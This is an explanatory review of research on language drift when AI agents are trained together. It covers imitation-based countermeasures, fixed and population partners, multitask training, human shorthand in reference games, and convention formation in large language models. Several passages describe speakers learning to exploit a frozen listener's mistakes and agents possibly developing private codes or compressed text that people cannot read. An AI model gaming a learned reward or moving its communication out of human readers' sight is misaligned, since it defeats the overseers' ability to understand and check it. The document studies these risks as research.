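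With $\alpha = 0.5$, SSIL translated into German about as well as S2P or SIL and finished with the highest English BLEU. It avoided the late collapse in runs of 200,000 steps. It gave human translations a higher probability than SIL did, but a lower one than S2P did. A run took 24 hours, the same as S2P, compared with 18 for SIL and 17 for training on the task reward alone.

The effect of the human sentences depends on when they enter the process. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing them with the teacher's messages during the student's imitation phase. The results were very sensitive to the proportions, and even the best mixture did worse than SSIL. The researchers suggest that examples from two different kinds of language make it harder for the student to find regularities.

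A similar mismatch may have caused S2P's collapse. Its human sentences came from TED talks, while the task used image captions. Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two parts of the S2P loss pushed the speaker's parameters. The directions were roughly unrelated at first, but they began to oppose each other at about the time English BLEU collapsed. They did not oppose each other with SSIL. The timing fits the mismatch explanation, but the directions would also oppose each other in a speaker that had already drifted, because imitation would pull it back towards ordinary English. The conflict could therefore be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

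### Does relearning only slow drift?

Lu and colleagues switched off SIL, the countermeasure to drift, partway through training, and the speaker's English then deteriorated. This doesn't show whether drift was also building up slowly while SIL was running.

Theory gives some reason to worry. If each generation of learners has a fixed 1 per cent chance of losing the original language, the language has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations and almost no chance of surviving 1,000. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that ideal learners can avoid this if later generations see slightly more examples. To keep the total chance of loss below $\varepsilon$, it is enough for generation $t$ to see

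$$m_t = \frac{4}{d^2}\,\ln\frac{n\,t}{\varepsilon\,p}$$

examples. Here $n$ is the number of possible languages, $p$ is the probability that learners give the original language in advance, and $d$ measures how different it is from its closest rival, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two equally likely languages, $d^2 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first generation needs 36 examples, the hundredth 72 and the ten-thousandth 109. The growth can be this slow because the risk in each generation shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, and the sum of those risks stays finite even over infinitely many generations.

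The theorem does not settle whether SIL prevents drift, because it assumes perfect statistical learners and no task reward, whereas SIL trains its teachers for task reward again in every round. Lu and colleagues cite the theorem as one inspiration for their method, but warn that a longer imitation phase could make a neural network overfit.

In the simple model of imitation, a wording that appears in 1 per cent of the examples gains very little in one round, but each student starts where the last one finished. A new wording would become the student's usual choice after about 40 rounds if every teacher arrived at it, but none would build up if each teacher invented a different one. SIL should therefore be good at removing random errors, but it can only delay a change that the task keeps favouring, such as the shift of "swordman" towards "spearman" in the strategy game.

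The longest runs in the translation game lasted roughly 60 rounds, and SSIL's English held up throughout. Slowing drift this much may be enough for someone training an agent for a limited time. The objection is stronger when training has no fixed end, especially with SIL alone, which has no human sentences to correct a change once the student has learned it.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody had to act on the English in these translation experiments, so the experiments could not reveal a private code like the one behind "Mike has a hat". SIL might even preserve such a code if it is regular, because a student could learn it from its teacher's examples.

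### Reinforcement learning and imitation in current models

Developers of large language models also combine reinforcement learning with imitation, mainly to improve performance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the usual order. The developers generated many candidate solutions, used reward signals to select good ones, cleaned the results and trained the model to imitate them, then applied reinforcement learning. Imitating successful output resembles one half of SIL, although SIL does not filter its teacher's messages for success.

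Other researchers mix the two kinds of training more closely. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) interleaves reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions to the hardest questions. *SRFT* (2025) combines both in a single stage and weights them according to how uncertain the model's predictions are.

Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning does not always help. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) tested an equally weighted sum of the two losses, which has the same form as S2P with $\alpha = 1$. On mathematics problems, training with this sum earned less reward than imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and less than reinforcement learning alone. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025), models for images and text that alternated between the two methods had accuracy between that of models trained only by imitation and that of models trained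 only by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also favours imitation first and reinforcement learning second.

These comparisons rank methods by accuracy or reward, which do not measure language drift. If returning to imitation made a model somewhat less accurate but its reasoning trace more readable, the rankings would show only the drop in accuracy. Similarly, S2P with $\alpha = 5$ would have looked like a failure in the translation game if only the German had been measured.

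The source of the examples also matters. *The Synergy Dilemma* notes that the reasoning traces in its earlier imitation experiments all came from other models. If those models' language has already drifted, relearning from their traces will pass on some of that drift.

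## Do fixed partners, many partners or many tasks prevent drift?

Fixed partners, many partners and many tasks can each reduce drift, but none reliably prevents it. A fixed partner cannot learn a private code, but a speaker can learn to exploit its mistakes. With several partners, a code that works for only one pair is no longer rewarded, but the whole group can still drift together. Training on several tasks protects word meanings in theory if the listener already favours English meanings, and it reduced drift by about a third in the one large experiment.

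### Training against a fixed listener

Facebook's researchers fixed one of their two negotiating agents in 2017 but did not measure how much this helped. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect of fixing a partner in their image game. They trained four of their speakers again, this time with rewards from the fixed listener, which had learned from human captions. The table shows success on difficult pairs of pictures.

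| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after fixed-listener training | Fixed listener, after joint training | Fixed listener, after fixed-listener training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Captioning and task reward at once | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

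After the change, people understood the speaker with the KL penalty better, but no better than the original captioning model, with which they had scored 78 per cent. The speaker that learned captioning and the game together got slightly worse, and the best reranker barely changed. If each figure is based on 400 human choices, as in the main experiment, none of these changes is larger than two standard errors.

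The pattern is clearer in the fixed listener's own scores, which became a worse predictor of human understanding once speakers trained to satisfy that listener. When the listener only tested the second and third speakers in the table, its scores matched people's exactly. When it supplied those speakers' rewards, it scored 12 and 7 points above people.

A speaker can exploit a frozen listener's mistakes because they stay the same throughout training. Wang and colleagues' speaker had exploited its listener's overconfidence about unfamiliar strings, so they averaged the predictions of up to 30 fixed listeners, each trained on different data from a different random start.

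Suppose there are three pictures, and one listener gives the target a probability of 0.98 when it reads a nonsense string. The speaker's loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is only 0.02. Now suppose there are 30 listeners, and ten give 0.98 to the target, ten to the second picture and ten to the third. The average probability of the target falls to a third, and the loss rises to 1.10. If all 30 give the target 0.95 when they read "blue circle", that message has a loss of only 0.05, so it is a better choice than the nonsense string.

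With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's words that came from the vocabulary of real descriptions rose from 1 per cent to 48 per cent. The speaker also did about as well with new listeners as with those it had trained with. Its messages were still far from good English, since they often repeated words and about half of their vocabulary had nothing to do with shapes or colours.

Wang and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs less compute, averaging up to 30 versions of a single listener with different random parts of its network switched off, but this did not help. The versions had all learned from the same data, so they probably shared most of their mistakes, and adding listeners helps little unless they make different mistakes.

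### Why a private code fails with the next partner

Partners that are still learning can also keep a speaker using English, as long as they have not all learned the same code. In the two-word game, the slope of the reward for a speaker's use of English is $2l - 1$, where $l$ is the probability that its listener reads a word in the English way. If $l$ has fallen to 0.2, the slope is −0.6, and training pushes the speaker further from English. If the speaker also plays with two listeners that read English correctly 90 per cent of the time, the average $l$ is 0.67, so the slope becomes +0.33 and training moves the speaker back towards English.

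*Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on conversations about photographs. A questioner who sees only a caption asks ten questions, and an answerer who sees the photograph replies to each. After each answer, the questioner estimates a list of numbers that describes the photograph's content. The reward for both is the improvement in that estimate.

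The agents first imitated human conversations about some 80,000 photographs. The researchers then phased in the reward, starting with the last of the ten rounds and extending it until it covered all of them, but a single pair of agents still drifted. Agarwal and colleagues quote the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his" as an example of talk that is informative but incoherent.

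In the community versions, either one questioner worked with three answerers or three questioners worked with one answerer. All started from the same pretrained parameters, and the program picked a partner at random for each batch of photographs. The researchers tested each answerer by having it rank 100 candidate answers to a question and noting where it placed the human answer. They also asked 61 people to rank the four systems' conversations about 102 photographs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

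| Training | Position of human answer | Relevance of answers | Grammar of answers | Grammar of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.3 | 2.09 | 2.20 | 2.16 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 7.1 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.67 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 5.5 | 2.28 | 2.05 | 2.24 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 5.6 | 1.84 | 1.98 | 1.91 |

Lower is better in every column. The single pair scored far worse than the others, while the communities' language was about as good as that of agents that had only imitated people. The communities could also still identify the photograph.

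Some of the benefit may come from each answerer training less. All the systems trained for equally long, so when there were three answerers, each took part in only about a third of the conversations and had less opportunity to drift. This cannot explain all of the benefit, because the lone answerer with three questioners took part in every conversation and still wrote much better English than the answerer in the single pair. A larger problem with the evidence is that people judged the conversations without having to use them, so they would not have noticed if a fluent, relevant answer had a private meaning for the agents.

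### Can a whole population drift together?

If every agent in a group swaps the same two words, every game ends as before, so a larger group does not give English a higher reward than any other shared code. It does change which code the group is likely to reach. Suppose one speaker divides its games equally among $N$ listeners, all of which start with the same $l$. The speaker uses English with probability $s$ and learns from every game, but each listener learns from only one game in $N$:

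$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2l - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_i} = \frac{2s - 1}{N}$$

With very small steps, the group settles on English if

$$\left(s - \tfrac12\right) + \sqrt{N}\left(l - \tfrac12\right) > 0$$

and on the reversed code if the sum is negative. With one listener, this is the earlier rule that $s + l$ must exceed 1. With nine, the listeners' starting habits count three times as much as the speaker's. A speaker at 0.2 and a single listener at 0.7 end up with the words reversed, while nine listeners at 0.7 would bring the same speaker back to English. But if the speaker starts at 0.7 and the listeners at 0.4, a single listener would learn English, whereas nine would pull the speaker into the reversed code.

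A group therefore protects words that its members already know well, but it can increase drift in words that most of them know badly. This is a concern when all the members are copies of one pretrained model, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, because they share the same weaknesses.

Most later studies of group size use agents that invent a code from nothing, so they can show whether size alone makes a code more general or easier for outsiders to learn, but not how well a group keeps English. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained 1, 10 or 50 pairs of agents to pick out one image from 1,024. On new photographs of faces, accuracy was 89.0, 91.1 and 90.7 per cent respectively. On a more varied collection, it fell slightly as pairs were added, from 96.1 to 95.8 to 95.3 per cent. Having speakers regularly imitate the most successful one in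 a sample helped more than adding pairs. With 50 pairs, imitation raised accuracy to 92.8 per cent on faces and 96.7 per cent on the other images.

One reason may be that the agents were too similar. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) found that enlarging groups of agents that all learned at the same speed did not improve their codes. When the agents learned at different speeds, speakers in larger groups agreed more closely, and similar objects were more likely to get similar messages. Fast speakers paired with slow listeners produced the most consistent codes, perhaps because a slow listener is almost a fixed one. But the large groups with different learning speeds did no better than the best groups of two speakers and two listeners. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, also finds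 no consistent advantage for larger groups, and *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication* mentions several other negative results.

Large groups of agents can agree on conventions of their own about as closely as small ones. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents succeeded in 99, 97 and 96 per cent of games respectively, and their scores for sharing conventions stayed between 91 and 92 per cent.

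*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) found a clearer benefit for agents that communicate by sketching. Sketches from larger groups were easier for unfamiliar agents from other groups to understand. This result may not carry over to language, because a sketch can resemble its subject, which may give separate groups something in common that arbitrary words do not.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, studied groups of agents that did use human language. They argue that a group with fixed membership gradually loses its initial diversity, until all its agents share the same private conventions. To prevent this, they keep old agents and continue to add new ones. A central listener trains with every speaker saved so far. The newest speaker then trains with that listener, trains again on human captions,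 and is added to the saved speakers. The same procedure trains a central speaker with the saved listeners.

The comparison used a game with ten photographs and 5,000 human captions. A model trained only on captions had a BLEU score of 24.2. Supervised self-play scored 26.1 with a single pair, 25.4 with a fixed group and 29.3 with the growing group. By this measure, only the growing group's English was better than the single pair's. People also had more success playing with agents from the growing group, both as listeners in 1,000 games and as speakers in 400.

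In another test, the researchers trained five growing groups separately, then swapped speakers and listeners between them. Success barely fell, whereas agents from fixed groups did noticeably worse with strangers. The human captions probably explain part of this result, because all the groups trained on the same captions and the central agents trained on them again just before testing. Without human data, separate groups would have had no common language to return to.

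### People as partners

Good results with other programs are a poor guide to results with people, even when the language shows no obvious damage. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used the photograph game with a person as the questioner. After nine questions, the person guessed from a pool of similar photographs until they found the right one. One version of the answerer had only learned to imitate people, and the other had also trained for reward with an artificial questioner.

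People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the imitation-only answerer and 7.19 with the reward-trained one, a difference well within the margin of error. When programs were paired with each other, training both for reward had cut the number of guesses from 5.6 to 4.7.

The other pairings suggest a simpler explanation than a private language. Nearly all the improvement came from better questions, and in the human games a person asked the questions. An artificial questioner trained by imitation needed 5.6 guesses with the imitation-only answerer and 5.3 with the reward-trained one, while a reward-trained questioner needed 4.7 with either. People also rated the two answerers about equally fluent, accurate and good at understanding questions. The experiment shows that gains made when programs play each other may not carry over to games with people, but it is weak evidence that drift was the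 cause.

This kind of testing is cheap. The researchers paid $5 for ten games, plus a bonus of up to $3, so the 560 completed games cost between $280 and $448 before any fees. Training with live partners would cost much more. Jacob and colleagues' agents played 15,000 games under each set of rules in their strategy game. At $5 for ten games, playing that many with people would cost at least $7,500 and take about 750 hours of their time.

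Researchers can reduce that cost by training a model to predict human judgements and using its predictions as the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. But such a model is also a fixed partner, and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. Their raters also only judged how a text read and did not have to act on it. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that their speakers could learn directly from human listeners' choices, but they used people only for testing. It is therefore unclear how many games with people a speaker would need to avoid private meanings.

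### One listener, several tasks

Jacob and colleagues proved that a second task can stop drift in the two-word game. In their version, an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, which pushes a button. In the first task, the correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square. In the second task, the colours are swapped. Each task has its own instructor, but the two instructors share one executor.

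Let $l$ be the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. If everyone uses English correctly, $l$ and $s_1$ are 1 and $s_2$ is 0. The slopes of the reward are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_1} = \tfrac12\left(l - \tfrac12\right) \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_2} = -\tfrac12\left(l - \tfrac12\right) \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l} = \tfrac12\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

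If the instructors start out identical, their effects on the executor cancel, so $l$ does not change at first. If $l$ is above one half, $s_1$ then rises and $s_2$ falls, and their growing difference raises $l$. By the theorem, an executor that starts with $l$ above one half never drifts, however badly the two identical instructors begin.

Suppose an executor starts at 0.6 and the instructors at 0.1. With the first task alone, the two probabilities add up to 0.7, so both fall to zero and "push red" comes to mean the blue button. With both tasks, and each step equal to the slope, $l$ is 0.60 after the first step, then 0.65, 0.75, 0.89 and finally 1.

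The proof depends on the instructors being identical at the start. If they differ, the same equations show that the executor keeps its English only when

$$l - \tfrac12 > \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt2}$$

An executor at 0.6 would therefore drift if $s_2$ exceeded $s_1$ by more than about 0.14. The proof also assumes exactly opposite tasks with equal weight, very small steps, and agents so simple that a single number describes each. The second task only ensures that the executor's initial preference for English decides the outcome. It doesn't make English more rewarding, since the agents would earn just as much if all three reversed the two messages.

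Jacob and colleagues then tried the idea in the strategy game where "swordman" had shifted towards "spearman". Players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. The instructor and executor first learned to imitate 5,392 human games, then trained with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for any other result. To create new tasks, the researchers changed how well each type of unit fought against the others. One executor served three instructors, each playing under different rules. The instructors began as identical copies, as in the theorem, but their tasks were not opposites.

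The researchers measured drift by calculating, for each unit named in the instructions, the probability that the executor built a different one, then adding up these probabilities. The total was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. Besides the effect in the theorem, the changing rules may have helped because mistaking a swordman for a spearman is less likely to increase reward under all three sets of rules than under one.

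They also paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. Under the original rules, the executor trained on one task won 48.4 per cent of games with this instructor, and the one trained on three tasks won 60.7 per cent. But the second executor had played three times as many games in total. Training the first for three times as long on its single task raised its win rate to 59.2 per cent, which removed most of the difference.

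Win rates also reflect skill at the game. The two executors won 65.7 and 76.5 per cent of games with the instructors they had trained with, and switching to the human-like instructor lowered these rates by similar amounts, 17.3 and 15.8 points. The count of wrong units is better evidence that multitask training preserved meanings, but Jacob and colleagues did not report it for executors with equal total training. They also did not test either executor with instructions from people.

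## How does drift differ from the shorthand people develop with each other?

Two people who often discuss the same thing soon find a short name for it, which an outsider may not understand. In 2017, Batra compared the Facebook bots' codewords to this habit in a passage that Snopes quotes: "This isn't so different from the way communities of humans create shorthands."

Like drifted language, human shorthand can be arbitrary and private. But people shorten a description once their partner has shown that they understand it, and they return to ordinary language with a stranger. The agents in the drift experiments generally had no reason to be brief and only one way of speaking to everybody.

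### From 41 words to 8

Psychologists study human shorthand with repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same odd figures to a partner again and again. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported in 1964 that the descriptions get shorter. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) gives the example of a figure that is first described as "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and eventually as "martini".

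Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of students on either side of a screen. Both students had the same 12 tangrams, black geometric shapes that vaguely resemble people, animals or objects. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange their own set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures reshuffled each time.

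In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". This became "the person ice skating that has two arms" in the second round and "the ice skater" by the fourth. On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last.

The matchers helped bring this about. They asked for more detail on 36 per cent of figures in the first round and 3 per cent in the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the two people work on a description together until both accept it, and that later references can be short because they rely on that agreement. Directors could also have used fewer words as a round went on because fewer figures remained. Descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each successive figure in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the last, when the pairs had names that worked regardless of which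 figures were left.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman repeated the experiment online with 83 pairs, who typed their messages. The program highlighted one figure at a time for the director and showed both players the result of each choice, so the researchers could see how directors responded to success and failure. Directors shortened their description of a figure more after the matcher had chosen it correctly than after an error. An error did not make the director's next description, of a different figure, any longer, so the effect was specific to the figure and not a general reaction to mistakes.

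Practice alone does not seem to produce shorthand. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1992 study by Hupet and Chantraine in which people repeatedly described the same targets for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

### What people leave out

Human shorthand looks a little like drifted English because it also loses grammar. Between the first and last rounds of the online experiment, directors dropped 94 per cent of their pronouns and 91 per cent of words such as "the" and "a", but only 59 per cent of their nouns. The drifted speaker in Lee and colleagues' translation game also lost many of its function words.

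The resemblance is superficial, because people tend to drop whole phrases. When they no longer need "with two arms", they drop all three words. To test this, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman used a program that links the words of a sentence according to their grammatical relations, then counted the links between each pair of dropped words. The average was 2.77, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 if words were dropped at random and more than 3 if mainly function words were dropped. These differences are small, but outside the range that chance produced in 100 simulations. In "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", by contrast, the speaker repeated the preposition but left out the rock formation.

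People are also more likely to keep words that distinguish one figure from the others. For each figure, the researchers picked the word in the first description that the director had used for the fewest other figures. That word survived to the last round about a quarter of the time or slightly more, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for a word picked at random. More than half of the words in the final descriptions had already appeared in the first. A reader of the whole conversation can therefore usually see where "the ice skater" came from, whereas no earlier message explained "punk" as a word for a child.

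People's choices are still partly arbitrary. In an experiment by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996), people in different conversations had only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for an object. Their names weren't always as short as possible, either. Pairs who had called something "the shoe" switched to a more specific name, such as "the pennyloafer", when the other objects were also shoes. Many kept the specific name after the other shoes had gone. They may have felt bound by the name they had agreed on, though people often give more detail than they need anyway.

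### When the partner changes

In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark showed that people who had not heard a pair's earlier descriptions often could not understand the names the pair ended up with, even if they spoke the same language. A stranger's failure to understand messages is therefore not enough to distinguish drift from human shorthand. How speakers behave when they meet the stranger is a more revealing test.

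In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), a director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with another. During the first six rounds, the second matcher sat silently beside the director, watched and listened over a video link, sat in the room without being able to see the figures, or did an unrelated task elsewhere, depending on the condition. Each condition had eight groups of three people.

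| Second matcher's experience | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard the conversation but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Knew nothing | 8.2 | 30.4 |

With a newcomer, directors went from about 8 words per figure back to 30. They also changed their grammar, mostly going back to wording like "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs". With somebody who had sat beside them, they kept using phrases like "the stair climber", which speakers use when the listener already knows the figure.

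The director and the newcomer then developed a shorthand of their own and were down to 6.7 words per figure by their sixth round. The director's earlier practice saved about 10 words per figure in the first of these rounds and very little after that. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found no case of a director simply announcing the old name ("Let's call this one stair climber"). Directors described the figure in full, so the newcomer could see why a short name fitted.

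Directors took longer to get the figures across to people who had watched by video than to those who had sat at the table, even though both had seen and heard the same amount and the directors knew it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that speakers trust shared knowledge more when the listener has taken part in the conversation, even silently. The video groups came from a different university, which weakens the comparison, although all the groups did about equally well in the first six rounds.

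The drifted speakers in Lazaridou and colleagues' image game wrote for human readers just as they wrote for the partner they had trained with, and people understood them less well. The speakers had no way to adjust, because nothing in their input identified the reader and they kept no record of earlier games. A person without that information would also have trouble knowing when to explain.

### Beliefs about a partner and a community

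Hawkins, Franke and colleagues explain people's flexibility by proposing that they keep track of two things, how their community uses words and how a particular partner does. The model calls the community's usage $\Theta$ and partner $k$'s usage $\phi_k$. After a conversation $D_k$ with that partner, a person updates both beliefs using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\,P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

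The first factor measures how well a supposed usage explains what this partner has said and chosen. The second makes a partner's usage likely to resemble the community's. The third is what the person already believes about the community. One conversation mainly changes the person's beliefs about that partner. If several partners use a word in the same way, the person concludes that the whole community probably does.

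The model also explains why descriptions start long and get shorter. A speaker who wants to refer to object $o$ gives each possible message $u$ a score:

$$U(u) = (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log L(o \mid u)\big] - w\,c(u)$$

$L(o \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener picks the right object, and its logarithm is averaged over the ways the listener might understand the words. The cost $c(u)$ is the number of words, and its weight $w$ was 0.24 in one of the simulations.

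Suppose there are two objects, and the speaker knows two words that might identify the right one. The speaker thinks each word has a 55 per cent chance of being understood as intended and a 45 per cent chance of misleading the partner. If the speaker uses both words, the partner is misled only when both go wrong, and the chance of that is about 20 per cent. If the words point to different objects, the partner has to guess.

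Suppose the partner picks the right object with probability 0.99 after understanding a message and 0.01 after misunderstanding it. At first, a one-word message scores −1.82 and a two-word message scores −1.45, so the speaker uses both words. After a few successes, the speaker might be 95 per cent sure of each word. A one-word message now scores −0.42 and a two-word message scores −0.55, so the speaker drops one word.

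Hawkins, Franke and colleagues simulated three kinds of agents in groups of four. Agents with only one set of beliefs for everybody would keep using a short name with a stranger. Agents with entirely separate beliefs about each partner would start from scratch every time. The third kind had both shared and partner-specific beliefs, and only these agents consistently went back to longer messages with a second partner and also needed less explanation with later ones.

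Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In a 2010 experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, people in communities of eight communicated by drawing with each of the other members in turn. They started afresh after the first few changes of partner, but later their opening drawings began to resemble the ones they had settled on before. The experiment had only four communities, so the pattern is only suggestive.

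Drift differs from shorthand largely because most artificial agents that develop conventions, including those trained by deep reinforcement learning, use one set of language habits with every partner. When task training changes what a speaker means by "punk", it changes the parameters that produce all the speaker's messages, and the speaker has no separate memory of how other people use the word. Training with many partners can make those habits suit more listeners, but the speaker still has only one set.

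### Are drifted codes efficient?

A code is efficient if it achieves the same understanding with less effort. Most drift experiments don't penalize the speaker for extra words, which corresponds to setting $w$ to 0 in the model above. Two words then always score higher than one, unless the speaker is completely certain how the partner will understand them.

The speaker in the translation game repeated itself until Lee and colleagues capped the length of its messages. They note that this repetition might help the listener. Because of the cap, the message lengths in their results are weak evidence of how long the messages would otherwise have been.

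Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues studied message length in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), using agents that invented a code from nothing. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but these agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and most messages were close to the maximum length. The long messages seemed to be easier for the listener to tell apart. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the code became more like human language in this respect. The agents did not start with English, so the experiment does not show how long drifted English would become.

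Reinforcement doesn't particularly encourage speakers to shorten long messages that work. If a speaker earns a reward for "the person ice skating, with two arms", training makes that whole description more likely next time. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues raise this objection to accounts of human conventions that rely on simple reinforcement. A speaker needs some reason to try a shorter version and some way of judging when it will be enough.

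Batra's example of a codeword, saying "the" five times to ask for five items, also takes more words than English, which needs only "five". The "Claudish" sentence that Sullivan and Koller quote uses seven words where plain English needs four. A few examples can't show that drifted language is always longer, but they are a reason not to assume that strange language must be compressed.

Word counts don't measure every kind of effort. A repetitive code could be efficient for the agents because it might be easier for a small network to learn or decode. Human shorthand saves effort for both people, since the speaker says less and the listener has less to interpret.

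### Do language models form conventions?

Large language models are trained on a great deal of human conversation and usually have access to everything said so far in the current one. So they could learn to shorten their descriptions during a conversation, as people do, without any change to their parameters. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models that could process images, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Each model described each of four similar pictures six times to a listener played by GPT-4.

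None of the models became more efficient unprompted. The descriptions from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude got longer, while two smaller open models mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then added increasingly specific instructions. When they told the models to shorten their messages as the game went on, the three stronger models did so but kept changing the words. This defeats much of the purpose, because the listener has to work out a new description each time. The three behaved much like people only when Hua and Artzi also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages.

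The models were better at understanding shorthand than at producing it. When Hua and Artzi gave them messages from real human games, GPT-4 became more accurate as the messages got shorter, much as human listeners do. The others improved less or only in simplified versions of the game. These models are old, and the results may not apply to current ones, but the results show that training on human text did not automatically teach them to produce shorthand.

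Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to develop this kind of shorthand. They used Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, as the speaker in simulated games with a listener model. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each picture, and the listener chose a picture after reading each description. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description over each one that was longer or had failed.

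They tested the trained speaker with people, using new pictures. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and people's success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, the messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. In one game the speaker stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures had kites. It also tended to reuse its earlier words and drop function words first, although the training included no examples of people doing this.

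The training had to reward both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer during a game. People understood it slightly better than the speaker trained for both, but they took longer to respond. When a speaker was trained only to be brief, a listener model, GPT-5-mini, could do little better than guess. The size of the benefit depends on the model. The full method shortened the messages of another model, Pixtral, by only 13 per cent.

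Training on simulated games could have led to drift, but people still understood the trained speaker's descriptions. This is probably in part because the listener was fixed and because the speaker learned from descriptions it had written before this training, which were mostly ordinary English. Its conventions also depend on the record of the current game. When the record is empty, the speaker starts with a full description, so it should be able to start again with a new partner, although Vaduguru and colleagues did not change partners mid-game.

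The experiment also included human speakers, some of whom didn't form conventions. They kept writing long descriptions with new wording each time, and listeners took longer to respond to them. People thus strongly tend to shorten their descriptions, but not everyone does, at least in typed games with strangers.

Whether a reward for brevity keeps language readable depends partly on who has to understand it. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted language models to compress text so that it would take up less of a model's limited working space. People could not read the compressed text, but models could still use it with little loss. The compression came from prompting, so it was not language drift, but it shows that a model rewarded for sending short messages to another model could save words without staying within English.

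## What happens when large language models are trained together?

Large language models can drift when they train together, but few researchers have looked for it. The clearest case comes from a game where players try to find a hidden enemy. In this game, a small language model drifted away from English when the KL penalty was too weak, and a team of players learned to expose the enemy by staying silent. Most other studies report only how well the team did. The faults they mention are mainly very short, empty or repetitive messages rather than new meanings for old words.

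### Weights, rewards and credit

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents whose results depend on one another. Each agent can be a language model with its own full set of weights, but this takes a lot of memory. To save memory, researchers can freeze one base model and train an adapter for each agent, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's output. They can also use the same weights for every agent and assign each its role in a prompt.

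A team reward gives every agent the same score, such as 1 for a correct final answer. In a contest, one agent's gain is the other's loss. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a training environment that can assign rewards to individual players, roles or whole sides.

Working out how much each message contributed is harder. The simplest method credits every message in a conversation with the final result. Other methods reward a message for what happens after it. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) has models discuss a question over several rounds, while another model, the verifier, estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. One of its rewards combines the score of an agent's own answer with the average scores of all the agents' answers in later rounds. Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.2, and the answers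 in each of the next two rounds average 0.9. If all rounds count equally, the first answer earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.67. Most of a message's reward can therefore come from helping other agents, whether or not a person could understand the message.

### One training step for a planner and a solver

Consider a team of two models that both see a mathematics question $x$. The planner writes a plan $m$, and the solver reads it and writes a solution $y$. Both receive a reward $R$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. With REINFORCE and a baseline $b$, the two sets of weights move in these directions:

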